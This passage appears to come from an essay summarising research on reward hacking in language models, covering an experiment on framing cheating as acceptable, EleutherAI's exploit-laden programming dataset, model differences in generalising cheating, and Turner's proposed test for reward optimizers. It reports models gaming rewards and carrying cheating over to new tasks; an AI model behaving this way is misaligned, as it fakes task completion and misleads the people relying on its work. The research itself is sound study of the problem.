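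When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. The tricks earned the same rewards in both cases, so what the model learned from them must have depended on how the instructions presented cheating, as one would expect from Turner's and Byrnes's accounts. However, the researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where they worked, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

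The effect may also depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than expected getting Qwen 3 models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. When they instead trained models on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS models carried the cheating over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

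None of these experiments fully tests whether a model pursues reward for its own sake. Turner has proposed a stricter standard, in which a model has to choose between completing a task and getting a higher reward signal without completing it. To count as a reward optimizer, the model would have to choose the higher signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also try to influence the signal directly, after ordinary training that included no instruction to maximise reward. He predicts that no model will meet this standard.
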